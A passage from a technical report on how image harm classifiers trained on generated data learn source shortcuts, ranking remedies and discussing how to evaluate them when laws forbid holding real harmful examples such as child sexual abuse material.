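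Attempts to remove everything that identifies a source have been less successful. Fomin tried seven standard remedies on prompt probes, including reweighting the examples and projecting out the directions that identify a dataset. They changed average accuracy on datasets left out of training by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. One remedy, domain-adversarial training, penalises features that a second classifier can use to identify the dataset. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points on average, but accuracy rose by 13 points on one dataset and fell by 9 on another.

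Reweighting had little chance of working, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class and reweighting cannot add examples of the other. The poor result for projection is harder to explain, because Wang, Zhu and colleagues improved deepfake detectors by suppressing about three directions. Both they and Feng and colleagues removed a few narrow cues, which may be easier than removing everything that identifies a dataset, since that overlaps with information about harm.

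### Which remedies to try first

This ranking is for a developer building a new training set. It starts with remedies that stop an example's source from predicting its label, followed by those that need few resources. Repairs come last, for faults that the tests still find.

| Rank | Remedy | What it leaves | Evidence from harm classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balance each generator across the labels | Coverage gaps and unrecorded differences | Indirect |
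| 2 | Add real examples to both classes at the same rate | Harms too rare to collect | Direct, but few controlled comparisons |
| 3 | Match length, format and compression | The generator's own traces | None |
| 4 | Use many generators | Traces that generators share | Direct, but probably due to coverage |
| 5 | Retrain the last layer or switch off components | Content the network never learned | Direct, but for other shortcuts |
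| 6 | Pass real images of both classes through the generator | Style and denoising traces | None, apart from edited pairs |

### When the developer may not hold the real examples

The crossed test needs real harmful examples, but the law forbids developers to hold them for some kinds of harm. Child sexual abuse material is the clearest case. Under the US rules that Kale and colleagues describe, AI developers generally cannot have real or generated examples, so they have nothing to put in either of the test's harmful groups.

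The law also restricts some images of adults. Guidance on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* sets out new pornography offences in England and Wales. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Criminalises Possession of Certain Porn Images Today* (2026), possessing certain pornographic images that depict strangulation, suffocation or simulated incest became a crime on 6 November. Test collections gathered before then may contain such images, so their owners need to check them.

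Martin (2026), in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*, reports that the regulator Ofcom will require large platforms to detect child sexual abuse material in public posts, even if nobody has seen and fingerprinted it before. The rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Platforms can't meet this requirement by matching uploads against a list of known images, so they will probably need classifiers.

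A body that can legally hold the material, such as a US reporting hotline or law enforcement, could run the missing part of the test. The authorised testers that the UK government plans to designate may not be able to, because permission to test AI models does not necessarily allow them to keep real images for testing classifiers.

The developer would give the body a finished classifier with its threshold already set and get back only the error rates for each group. About 300 images per group would give a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. A US hotline is not allowed to generate such images, so its generated group could include only images that people had reported to it. It would have to work out which of those images were generated, and deepfake detectors are too unreliable to settle that on their own.

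Without such a partner, the developer can still compare false alarms on harmless photographs and harmless generated images, and run the encoder–decoder test. These tests show whether the classifier responds to an image's source, but not how much harm it misses.

If the law allows generated harmful examples and only the real ones are missing, the developer can go further and estimate the missing group's scores. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score is close to the sum of one part for content and another for source. If that holds for the harm classifier, then

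real harmful ≈ generated harmful + real harmless − generated harmless.

In the lopsided worked example, the classifier scored generated images that look unsafe at +5.14, real images that look safe at −5.14, and generated images that look safe at +0.75. The estimate for real images that look unsafe is 5.14 − 5.14 − 0.75 = −0.75, which is the score the classifier gave them. The method assumes that real harm looks like generated harm, so it can't detect a coverage gap.

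Real images from a related but lawful category can serve as a proxy for prohibited ones. *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), a study of a safer version of CLIP, used real unsafe images from NudeNet's data, SMID and public URLs, with 10,000 safe images as distractors. A developer could measure how much recall drops between generated and real images in the lawful category and expect a similar drop in the prohibited one. This estimate is rough because the drop can differ between categories, as it did for MultiHeaded on sexual and violent images. Testing on a proxy also can't show whether the classifier has learned the forms that prohibited material takes in practice, so an organization that may lawfully hold that material still has to measure recall on it.
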